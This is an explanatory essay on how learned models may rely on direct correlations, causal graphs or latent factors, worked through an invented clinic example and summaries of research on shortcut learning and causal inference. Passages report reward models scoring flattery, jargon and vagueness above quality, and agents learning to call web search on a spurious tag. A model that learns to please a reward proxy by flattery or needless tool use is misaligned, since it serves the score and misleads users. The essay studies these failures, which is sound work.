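# Correlations, causal graphs and latent factors in learned models, and how to tell which one a model uses

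## Three explanations of the same data

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded answers in a set of examples. Because training compares only the answers, a model can reach a correct prediction in several ways. It may use a direct correlation, a rule that predicts an outcome from an observed cue because the two occurred together, with no account of why. It may have learned a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Or it may estimate a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that explains why several observed quantities vary together. All three can give identical answers on familiar data, but their answers differ when conditions change.

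In an invented example, a clinic records many patients' inflammation (A), pain (B) and the days of sick leave they later took (Y). To keep the arithmetic easy, we standardise each quantity by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. If patients take 10 days of leave on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days, Y = −1 means 6 days.

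Every pair of the three correlates at 0.64. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and for standardised quantities it has a handy reading: patients with A = 1 average 0.64 on pain and 0.64 on sick leave, and patients with A = 2 average 1.28 on both. (This takes for granted that the relationships are straight lines with bell-shaped noise around them, as they are throughout the example.)

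### A rule, a graph and a hidden severity

The plainest thing to do with the records is to fit a formula for Y. The best one is

Y = 0.39A + 0.39B

The weights are less than 0.64 because A and B overlap. A patient with high inflammation usually has a lot of pain too, so adding 0.64 for each would count the shared part twice. The exact weight is 0.64/(1 + 0.64). Statisticians call this kind of forecast a conditional prediction. It estimates the average Y among patients with given values of A and B, but doesn't explain why Y varies with them. Its error variance, the average squared miss for individual patients, is 0.50. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error variance of 1, so inflammation and pain together account for half of the variation in sick leave.

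A doctor might offer a story. Inflammation causes pain, and inflammation and pain each keep people at home. As a diagram, that is an arrow from A to B and an arrow from each of them to Y. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams like this in the 1920s and put a number on each arrow. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains the number as the amount by which the effect rises when the cause rises by one unit, whether the rise comes from inside the system or from outside it. In the doctor's graph the numbers are 0.64 for A → B and 0.39 for each arrow into Y:

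B = 0.64A + noise

Y = 0.39A + 0.39B + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects the quantity on the left. Each equation describes a mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes, so it runs in only one direction. A missing arrow is also a causal claim. Leaving out the arrow from Y to A means assuming that staying at home does not affect inflammation.

The graph reproduces the correlations in the records. Inflammation (A) affects sick leave (Y) directly (0.39) and through pain (B) (0.64 × 0.39 = 0.25), for a total correlation of 0.64. Pain and sick leave also correlate at 0.64, partly because pain affects sick leave and partly because inflammation affects both. The equation for Y is the same as the earlier forecasting formula, with a noise variance of 0.50.

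Another doctor looks at the same records and suspects an infection. Its severity, Z, appears nowhere in them. A severe infection inflames tissue, hurts and keeps people in bed, while inflammation and pain have no effect of their own on sick leave:

A = 0.8Z + noise

B = 0.8Z + noise

Y = 0.8Z + noise

Each variable has its own noise with variance 0.36, so its total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, as required. Any two of the three variables have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

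Z, the severity, can't be observed, so on this account a forecast of Y starts by estimating Z from A and B. The estimate is 0.49A + 0.49B, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives the same forecast as before, 0.39A + 0.39B. The error variance is also still 0.50, but here it has two sources. Y's own noise contributes 0.36, and the other 0.14 comes from uncertainty about the severity, because A and B are noisy signs of it.

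Someone who could measure Z directly would get the error down to 0.36 and would have no further use for A and B. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off: once an observer knows C, learning A adds nothing to a forecast of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad one time in ten. Bad food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and each falls ill with probability 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill 7.3% of the time, where unconnected illnesses would coincide only 2.9% of the time. But for anyone who already knows the state of the food, one actor's illness is no evidence about the other's. (Inference in the opposite direction stays uncertain. When both actors are ill, the probability of bad food is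 about 0.88.)

The rule, the graph and the hidden severity yield the same forecast for every patient, with the same error. More records of the same kind would not separate them. The other correlations would not help either, because both doctors' explanations reproduce all of them. The graph has three adjustable strengths, the factor account has three adjustable links to Z, and there are only three correlations to match. Pearl puts the general point, which has been proved, in medical terms: the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases contains no information about whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

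The same ambiguity arises with more than three variables. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) proved that a hidden common cause, direct mutual influence and selection on a common effect can all produce exactly the same distribution of yes-or-no data, such as right and wrong answers on a test. For normally distributed measurements, *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) gives the algebra that turns a factor model into an equivalent network of direct links. The clinic example leaves out selection. If people come to a clinic only when their inflammation or their pain gets bad enough, the clinic's records will show a correlation that the wider population lacks.

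### A drug that sets inflammation

Suppose the clinic now gives every patient a drug that sets inflammation to A = −2, two standard deviations below average, and acts directly on nothing else. How much sick leave will the patients take?

Setting a variable from outside like this is an intervention. It is written do(A = −2) to distinguish it from finding a patient whose inflammation happens to be −2. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains that intervening changes the system, whereas conditioning on a value only narrows attention to the cases that have it. On the diagram, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable, because its usual causes no longer decide its value. All the other mechanisms stay the same. In their example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise together in hot weather. Closing the ice cream shops removes the arrow from temperature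 to ice cream sales and does not affect crime.

Before the drug is given, the accounts agree that patients with A = −2 have an average sick leave of 0.64 × −2 = −1.28. On the graph account, this is the combined effect of low inflammation and the low pain it causes. On the factor account, low inflammation is evidence of a mild infection. Z averages −1.6 in these patients, so their sick leave averages 0.8 × −1.6 = −1.28.

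The explanations no longer give the same predictions once patients take the drug. In the graph, inflammation (A) has no incoming arrow to remove. The drug lowers inflammation to −2, which lowers pain to an average of −1.28. Sick leave then gets 0.39 × −2 = −0.78 from inflammation and 0.39 × −1.28 = −0.50 from pain, for an average of −1.28. One standard deviation of sick leave is 4 days, so under the graph the drug saves about five days per patient.

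On the factor account, the drug removes the arrow from Z to A, so the patients lose one sign of their illness, but the infection stays as severe as it was. Pain and sick leave both depend on the infection, so both average 0, and the patients take 10 days of leave as before.

The rule doesn't account for drugs, but the clinic can still apply it. Suppose the second doctor was right about the infection. Every record now shows A = −2, B averages 0, and the rule gives 0.39 × −2 + 0.39 × 0 = −0.78. The clinic would plan for about three days less leave per patient, but leave would not fall, because low inflammation is no longer a sign of a mild infection.

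| Average of Y | Patients found with A = −2 | After do(A = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph account | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| Factor account | −1.28 | 0 |
| Forecast from the rule, where the factor account is true | −1.28 | −0.78 |

If the first doctor had been right, the rule would have correctly predicted −1.28 after the drug, because it would have matched the mechanism that produces Y. So the same formula can be sound or misleading depending on facts that the records do not contain.

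Even a forecaster who correctly believes in the infection needs to know about the drug to get the right answer. Given only A = −2 and B = 0, the forecaster would estimate severity as 0.49 × −2 = −0.98 and forecast −0.78, the same wrong answer the rule gives. To avoid this, the forecaster has to discard inflammation as evidence and predict from pain alone, using the formula 0.64B.

The arithmetic also depends on the drug having no other direct effects, an assumption that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out for interventions in general. If the drug also dulled pain, the equation for B would have to change too.

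The drug causes a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. According to Pearl, ordinary statistics works well while conditions stay the same, but causal analysis is needed when they change. A shortcut is a direct correlation that works on the training data but fails under the conditions that matter, as the rule does in the world of the hidden infection.

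Without giving anyone the drug, the clinic might have chosen between the doctors by looking for the simpler explanation. The graph produces three equal correlations only if two of its arrows have a very particular weight, while the factor account produces them by using one number, 0.8, three times. This gives the clinic some reason to lean towards the infection.

People disagree about how strongly such a preference for simplicity counts as evidence. *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal*, an essay about rain, sprinklers and wet pavements, builds two arrow diagrams from one set of records, a sensible one and one in which wet pavements cause rain. Both give a 1/4 chance of rain and the same answer to every other question about the records. They differ only in what they predict would happen if someone kept the pavement dry with a tarpaulin. A commenter points out that the sensible diagram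 needs eight numbers and the absurd one nine, so simplicity favours the correct diagram. Another replies that changing the labels (for example, from "wet" to "camping" and from "rain" to "tired") leaves the arithmetic alone and makes the nine-number diagram the right one. The reply seems correct as far as it goes. Simplicity can still shift the odds, but choosing the simpler diagram gives the wrong answer whenever the true one needs more numbers.

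### Causes in the world and causes in the network

Suppose the clinic hands its forecasting to a neural network. A network takes in numbers, here A and B, passes them through a series of calculations and puts out a forecast. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of research on what goes on inside networks, defines a component as anything in the network that takes a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. Training might produce something as small as this, with a single component and a single activation H:

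H = 0.49A + 0.49B

output = 0.8H

The model's forecasts are as accurate as inflammation and pain allow. The two lines of arithmetic don't determine whether H is an estimate of the infection's severity or just an intermediate sum, because using the rule and predicting by way of Z are the same calculation here.

Those two lines still describe causation. Setting H to 0 by hand makes the output 0, and raising A by one raises the output by 0.39. Researchers therefore treat the network itself as a causal model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general version, in which the variables are the internal states and outputs, and the causal graph is the network's own computation graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does the same for a small network with two hidden layers, where interventions include setting a neuron to zero and pasting in an activation from a different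 run.

But any network has causation of this sort, whatever it has learned. Intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, and these links reproduce the network's architecture. An untrained network with random weights would pass the same test. In the clinic where the infection alone causes sick leave, inflammation has an effect of 0.39 on the network's output but none on sick leave. It would be a mistake to report the 0.39 as a fact about patients, because it was measured inside the network.

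Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, distinguish within-model causality (which internal states of the network cause its output) from behind-data causality (what causes what in the world that produced the training data). They object that some earlier experiments mixed the two. In those experiments, each symbol in a sequence depended on the symbol a fixed number of places before it, so by design, a network that tracked positions would appear to have found the true causes.

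Their own experiment removes that coincidence. They trained 45 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models), each with 4,051 adjustable numbers, on groups of three symbols. One symbol gave the value of a common cause and the other two gave the values of its effects, in shuffled order so that position carried no information. The trained networks' predictions showed screening off. Once the cause had appeared, switching the value of one effect changed the prediction of the other by no more than the networks' ordinary error. Switching the value of the cause changed the prediction by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.60 in the true process.

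Mohammadpour and Franke also intervened inside the networks. When they shifted the activations that seemed to carry a belief about the cause, the predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect moved together, close to how Bayes's rule (the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) requires. This is far better evidence for a latent factor than the two-line clinic network offers, although it comes from networks vastly smaller than those in use. It does not establish which way the causal arrows point. They grant that their set-up cannot reveal the exact causal role of the "cause" symbol. A chain from one effect through the supposed cause to the other effect would produce the same screening off.

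Whatever a network's size, its score on familiar data does not show which features it relies on. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels differ from them. The task made such errors likely because colour was as good a guide as shape on every training picture, so the 26% should not be generalised to other networks.

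A network can also combine accounts. A larger clinic network might take half of its forecast from the direct rule and half from a severity estimate that ignores inflammation whenever the record mentions the drug. On the old records, its forecasts would match all the others. After the drug, in the world of the hidden infection, it would forecast −0.39 on average. None of the accounts gives that number, so a test designed to identify a single account would give the wrong answer. We therefore need to find out which account a trained network uses and whether it could be using several at once.

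## Direct correlations

A network uses a direct correlation when its output still follows a cue after the link between the cue and the target is broken. The clinic's rule does this when it predicts less sick leave for patients who took a drug that lowered their inflammation.

A wrong forecast alone does not show that a network relies on a direct correlation with inflammation, because a forecaster who reasons from the underlying infection would also be wrong without knowing about the drug. A fair test therefore includes the drug in the network's input. If the patient's record lists the drug, and the network has had some way to learn what the drug does, but its forecast still falls with inflammation, then the network is using inflammation as a direct cue.

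Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, apply the same idea to language-model agents, which can call tools such as a web search while they work on a question. Write x for the question, a for an irrelevant tag attached to it and T for the tool. The agent follows the tag if

P(calls T | x, a) ≫ P(calls T | x)

and calling T makes a correct answer no more likely than not calling it. To measure this, they put each question to the agent twice, once with the tag and once without, and subtract one rate of tool calls from the other. The question's own words show whether a search would help, so the agent has what it needs to ignore the tag.

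### Where the correlations come from

A cue can correlate with a target without causing it. The two may have a common cause. For example, a hidden infection may cause both inflammation and sick leave. The target may also cause the cue. A thermometer reading predicts a fever because the fever raises the reading.

Selecting which examples to include in a dataset can strengthen a correlation or create one. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, drew several training sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from one web collection. In a random draw, the association between a picture's topic and its camera settings was 0.255, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, without altering any pictures, the association rose to 0.396.

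Other correlations are accidents of how someone collected the data. In ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Stojnić and colleagues found a weak association (0.067 in the larger version) between what a picture shows and the compression settings of its JPEG file, although no subject requires a particular level of compression. A small sample can also produce a chance correlation that disappears in a fresh sample, like the one that Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show between the phase of the moon and air quality.

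Many cues predict an outcome well without causing it. A thermometer has no effect on a fever, but its reading is good evidence of one and misleads only when something else changes it, such as a hot drink. Bell and Wang give a similar example in which the cue and the outcome share a cause. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could forecast tides from moonlight fairly well, even though changing the tide would not change the light.

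A correlation is a shortcut only relative to some set of conditions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) mean conditions harder than standard benchmarks, such as real-world use. Researchers use the related word "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang coded 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. In these papers, researchers called a cue spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, did harm, or was one no person would use. A cue can be spurious in some of these senses but not others. JPEG compression is irrelevant to dogs and no person would notice it, but a network that uses it may well score better on pictures from the same source.

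### Why training favours easy cues

Training reduces the network's error by any means available. Suppose the clinic's network receives inflammation at full size but pain at a tenth of its size, because pain was recorded in different units. All weights start at 0, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to how quickly that change reduces the error. The first step moves the inflammation weight ten times as far as the pain weight. The pain weight also multiplies an input a tenth the size, so inflammation's part of the forecast grows a hundred times as fast as pain's.

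The forecast soon comes close to 0.64A, which cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.59. Adding pain would cut it only to 0.50, so training can remove little more error by raising the pain weight. A model this simple eventually reaches 0.39A + 0.39B, but if training stops early, it forecasts from inflammation alone, even though pain is just as informative.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). Each of their artificial examples belonged to one of two classes and carried two hidden numbers, a "core" and a "shortcut". The sign of the core number matched the class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. They mixed both numbers into a list of 100 inputs and made the shortcut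 more available by multiplying its contribution, in some runs by 64.

After training on 3,200 examples, the networks classified 900 test points that covered all combinations of the two numbers evenly, including those where the numbers pointed to opposite classes. The best possible classifier also uses the shortcut number to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues measured bias as how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1.

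When both numbers were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the available one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, had little bias.

A theoretical result in the same work gives the trade-off for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a measure of its predictivity. Since μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the formula implies that the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong in the input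 as the other. The proof uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so 1.24 is only a rough guide to real networks.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in ordinary data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports a 2026 follow-up experiment in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

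Availability helps explain why networks trained on Waterbirds, a 2020 image dataset, often classify a bird by its background. The dataset shows water birds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird a 99% reliable guide to the label while gradually making the background more predictive. The networks' accuracy on birds shown against the mismatched background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Their accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out its colour.

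Bell and Wang retell the X-ray case from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. A network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of what drove its output highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, so it helped the network identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

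### Shortcuts in current models

Training on millions of pictures doesn't stop networks from using such cues, even ones nobody can see. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and recompressed every training picture. They varied the probability that a picture got its category's setting from run to run. As that probability rose, the trained networks did worse on the original test pictures and better on test pictures recompressed in the same way. A simple classifier could also detect other traces, such as resizing and the make of camera, more easily from the networks' features, although the experiment had tied only compression to the categories.

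Larger models are not reliably better at ignoring misleading correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures with text. In one test, UrbanCars, the model must tell whether a picture shows a city car or a country car when the background and a second object, such as a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer. Each model's score is its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object that it handled worst. Across the 194 models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Two models that both got about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

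The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered set averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation. That claim seems too strong, because the averages cover different model designs and the curated set included an enhancement besides filtering.

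A cue can also be reliable in almost every picture but fail on a rare one. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models from early 2025 on pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. When asked to count details such as the legs or stripes, the models scored 100% on unaltered pictures and 17.05% on altered ones.

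The perfect score doesn't prove that the models could count, since they could have answered from memory. But if poor counting were the only problem, the wrong answers should have been more scattered. Instead, 75.7% of all answers on the altered pictures matched the familiar number. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all five tested here, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

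In text, the cue can be a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 statements of fact, in which each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, statements about which country a place is in followed one sequence, and statements about the genre of a work followed another. The largest model correctly completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, but 40% when the same facts appeared in the pattern of another kind of fact.

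Swapping key words for their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", barely affected accuracy (93%) as long as the question kept its usual sentence pattern. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would have done equally well with any pattern. But the pattern wasn't sufficient by itself, since accuracy fell to 13% with random words of the right parts of speech.

Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence about models in wide use. On a task of judging the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms fell from 69% in familiar patterns to 36% in unfamiliar ones. They call their results for this model speculative because they can't confirm that it trained on the dataset. Their sorting of the prompts also weakens the evidence, because they counted a pattern as familiar for a given question if the model had answered correctly with it, and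 unfamiliar otherwise. A pattern that was difficult for any other reason would also count as unfamiliar, so some of the gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between pattern and subject.

Agents can learn shortcuts that affect their intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which do not. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that resembled a web-index label. When they attached the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. For an agent trained without the tag, adding it changed the search rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The first agent's answers were almost as accurate with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking only final answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

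Tags that suggested Python code had no comparable effect when attached to the mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues think the reason is competence: the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but hardly improved at mathematics, so it never formed a strong habit for the tag to trigger. This explanation is plausible but not established, since there are only two tasks to compare. The meaning of the tag matters too, as code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. In the same setting, the extra searches almost disappeared when a second language model judged each tool call and training penalised the unnecessary ones.

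### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The mark doesn't record why the person chose that answer, so the reward model can learn to score answers by a trait that often accompanies quality instead of by quality itself.

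*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traits in 2,500 training pairs. Raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one trait (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness), and compared the choices of four reward models with those of people.

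The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across all the rewritten pairs, having more of a trait correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with the models' preference. Lists were an exception because people liked them too. The models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15% of cases, so a preference for lists was mostly not a shortcut here. The human preferences come from 100 pairs per trait, with three judgements of each pair.

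A correlation between two traits can mislead a reward model even when both traits affect the preferences it learns from. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated artificial preferences that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They trained reward models on only the texts and preferences, varying how strongly the two traits were correlated, and tested them on new answers with either the same correlation or a negative one.

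| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy under familiar conditions barely changes from row to row, so it is almost no help in predicting the losses in the last column. The correlation in training can't explain all of those losses, since accuracy also falls by almost five points in the top row. Still, the third row is close to ordinary practice, because the two traits correlate at 0.63 in the full dataset.

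Their other experiment concerns a common cause, the rater's purpose, which affects both the prompt and the judgement of the answers. People checking whether a model is helpful tend to write ordinary requests, while people checking whether it is harmless write provocative ones. When purpose and type of prompt always matched in training, all three designs of reward model scored just below 55% on mismatched cases. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches.

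Correcting a model's reliance on one cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can shift a reward model's reliance to other cues, most likely flattery and a confident tone. Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite in image models, where suppressing compression traces also weakened the influence of other traces.

### A lookup table for every situation

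The clinic could replace its formula with a table that lists the average sick leave for every possible kind of patient. If the clinic filled it in from the old records, the table would repeat the rule's mistake and give −0.78 for A = −2 and B = 0, with or without the drug.

Now the clinic adds a column for the drug and fills in the new rows with data from patients who took it. If the hidden infection is real, the row for treated patients with average pain correctly gives 0. If the clinic also added columns for every other treatment and circumstance, the table would be right about every intervention, even though it has no causal arrows and no variable for the infection.

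Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a standard result about when averages like these can be used to estimate effects. It requires that the recorded outcome is the one the treatment produced, that who gets which treatment does not depend on how they would respond, and that every treatment has some chance of occurring. A randomised trial can meet these conditions. If the second doctor is right, the old records don't, because the patients with low inflammation were mostly those with mild infections.

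The complete table is still a direct correlation in one sense, since each row goes straight from what the clinic observes to a forecast without explaining why. But it doesn't keep relying on inflammation when the drug has broken the link between inflammation and the outcome, because it has separate rows for when the drug is taken. It can't be a shortcut either, because there are no conditions in which it fails. Calling it "only a correlation" describes how it works but understates what it can predict, since no test of its forecasts could distinguish it from a correct causal graph.

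A table of direct correlations can be far larger than a causal graph covering the same interventions. With 20 yes-or-no quantities, each of which someone may leave alone, set to yes or set to no, the table has to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of interventions. A causal graph in which each quantity has at most three direct causes needs at most 8 probabilities per quantity, 160 in all, from which the rest can be calculated. If a new painkiller changes how inflammation produces pain, the graph needs a new rule for pain, while the table needs new entries wherever pain makes a difference.

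No table could list every possible prompt and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that preference data contain only a small fraction of these, often with a single person's rating for each. A trained network has to fill in the missing entries, and it may do so by extending a correlation it has already learned or by working from causes.

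## Causal graphs

If the clinic's network uses causal relationships, its forecasts should reflect them. The strength of this evidence depends on what the network has to predict correctly.

The weakest requirement is that the network's forecasts respect the independences the graph implies. Suppose inflammation (A) affected sick leave (Y) only through pain (B), as in the graph A → B → Y. Pain would screen off inflammation from sick leave, so a network that had learned this graph would ignore A once it had B. (The clinic's records rule this chain out, because under it A and Y would correlate at 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41.) But, as in Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment, screening off doesn't show which way the arrows point. The reversed chain, Y → B → A, implies the same independence, so a network could pass this test with every arrow the wrong way round. The first doctor's graph can't be tested this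 way, because it has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independences.

Questions about interventions are harder to answer correctly. Patients observed with pain (B) at −2 average −1.28 on sick leave. If a painkiller sets pain to −2, the first doctor's graph loses its arrow from inflammation (A) to pain, inflammation stays at its average of 0, and sick leave averages 0.39 × −2 = −0.78. A network that has learned the graph must give both answers for the same level of pain, provided its input shows whether that level was observed or set by the painkiller.

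A large enough lookup table could pass that test too, if the clinic had filled it in from trials. The most demanding requirement is to change one mechanism while keeping the others. Suppose a new treatment halves the effect of inflammation on pain, so that B = 0.32A + noise. The clinic retrains the network on treated patients' inflammation and pain, but has no figures yet for their sick leave. Treated patients with A = −2 now average −0.64 on pain, so their sick leave should average 0.39 × −2 + 0.39 × −0.64 = −1.03, compared with −1.28 before. A network with a separate mechanism for pain would forecast −1.03 without being trained on any treated patient's sick leave.

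### Why records alone do not settle the graph

According to a well-known argument, passive prediction can't teach a network a causal graph. Several graphs fit the same observations, and training rewards the network only for fitting those observations, so it wouldn't favour one of these graphs over the others.

The first premise has a proof. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. The average sick leave of patients found with A = −2 belongs to the seeing layer, and the average after do(A = −2) belongs to the doing layer.

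Imagining means working out how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, suppose a patient has inflammation A = 1, pain B = 1 and sick leave Y = 2. Under the first doctor's graph, inflammation accounts for 0.64 of the pain, leaving 0.36, and inflammation and pain together account for 0.78 of the sick leave, leaving 1.22. These remainders are peculiar to the patient and stay the same when inflammation is changed to −1. Pain would then have been 0.64 × −1 + 0.36 = −0.28, and sick leave would have been 0.39 × −1 + 0.39 × −0.28 + 1.22 = 0.72.

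A layer "collapses" into a lower one if every causal model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. By the causal hierarchy theorem, a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse. The top layer can still collapse into the one below it in special cases. For example, if a coin toss decides X and Y copies X, experiments are enough to answer every question about what would have happened.

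Observations alone never determine the effects of interventions in a causal model whose variables depend on one another. For any such model, Bareinboim and colleagues construct another in which one hidden variable determines all the observed ones, and the observed ones don't affect each other. Both models produce exactly the same observational data, but in the second, setting one observed variable changes none of the others. The second doctor did much the same by proposing a hidden infection.

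The theorem covers what follows from records without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and they devote much of their work to assumptions that make causal conclusions possible. One is faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only because two effects cancel exactly. With assumptions like this, researchers can often infer part of the graph from records.

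*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that the theorem applies even to neural networks, which can approximate practically any function. Xia and colleagues built causal models out of networks, with one network for each variable. Each network takes in the variable's direct causes and some random noise, and two networks can share noise to represent a hidden common cause. They proved that, for any causal model of the kind they studied, some such set of networks reproduces all three layers exactly. They also proved that training the networks to match the records almost never guarantees correct answers about interventions, because weights that give wrong answers can fit the records equally well.

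Supplying the graph can fix this. Xia and colleagues restrict each network to the direct causes the graph allows, then train two copies on the same records. One copy makes the effect being estimated as large as the records permit, and the other makes it as small as they permit. If both give the same value, the graph and the records together determine the effect. In the clinic, given the first doctor's graph and no hidden causes, both copies would put sick leave after do(A = −2) at −1.28. If the graph also allowed a hidden cause of all three variables, one copy could give −1.28 and the other 0.

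Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on eight graphs. In the four where the records are in theory enough to determine the effect, the gap between the copies slowly closed, and in the other four it grew and stayed wide. They also fitted an ordinary model, without a graph, to the four solvable cases. It matched the records more closely as they added data, but its estimate of the effect was wrong in three of the four. The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary model could not represent an intervention. They used its P(y | x) to estimate P(y | do(x)), which was correct only on the graph where the two are equal.

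So the first premise holds for plain records. But many networks also train on other kinds of data, and what they learn depends on more than how well they fit it.

### Text that reports experiments

A language model trains on text, which includes the results of other people's experiments. Medical journals would report that the anti-inflammatory drug saves patients about five days of leave if the first doctor is right, and no change if the second is. The two doctors' worlds have identical patient records but different journals, so predicting the next word of a trial report well requires a different answer in each.

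*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. The variables of one causal model, the "meta" model, can be facts about another causal model. Observing the meta model is then enough to answer questions about interventions in the other model.

Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to national wealth. In their simplified version, a country is rich with probability 1/2. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability 1/2 and, independently, has many laureates with probability 1/2, while a poor country does neither. Many laureates are therefore found in 1/4 of all countries and 1/2 of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at 1/4. The consumption figures alone aren't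 enough to deduce this, but a reader could work it out after also reading the sentence "wealth causes both".

Zečević and colleagues don't think this makes language models causal. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact appeared in its training text and repeating it minimised the training error. Such a model, which they call a "causal parrot", would repeat false causal claims from its training text as readily as true ones.

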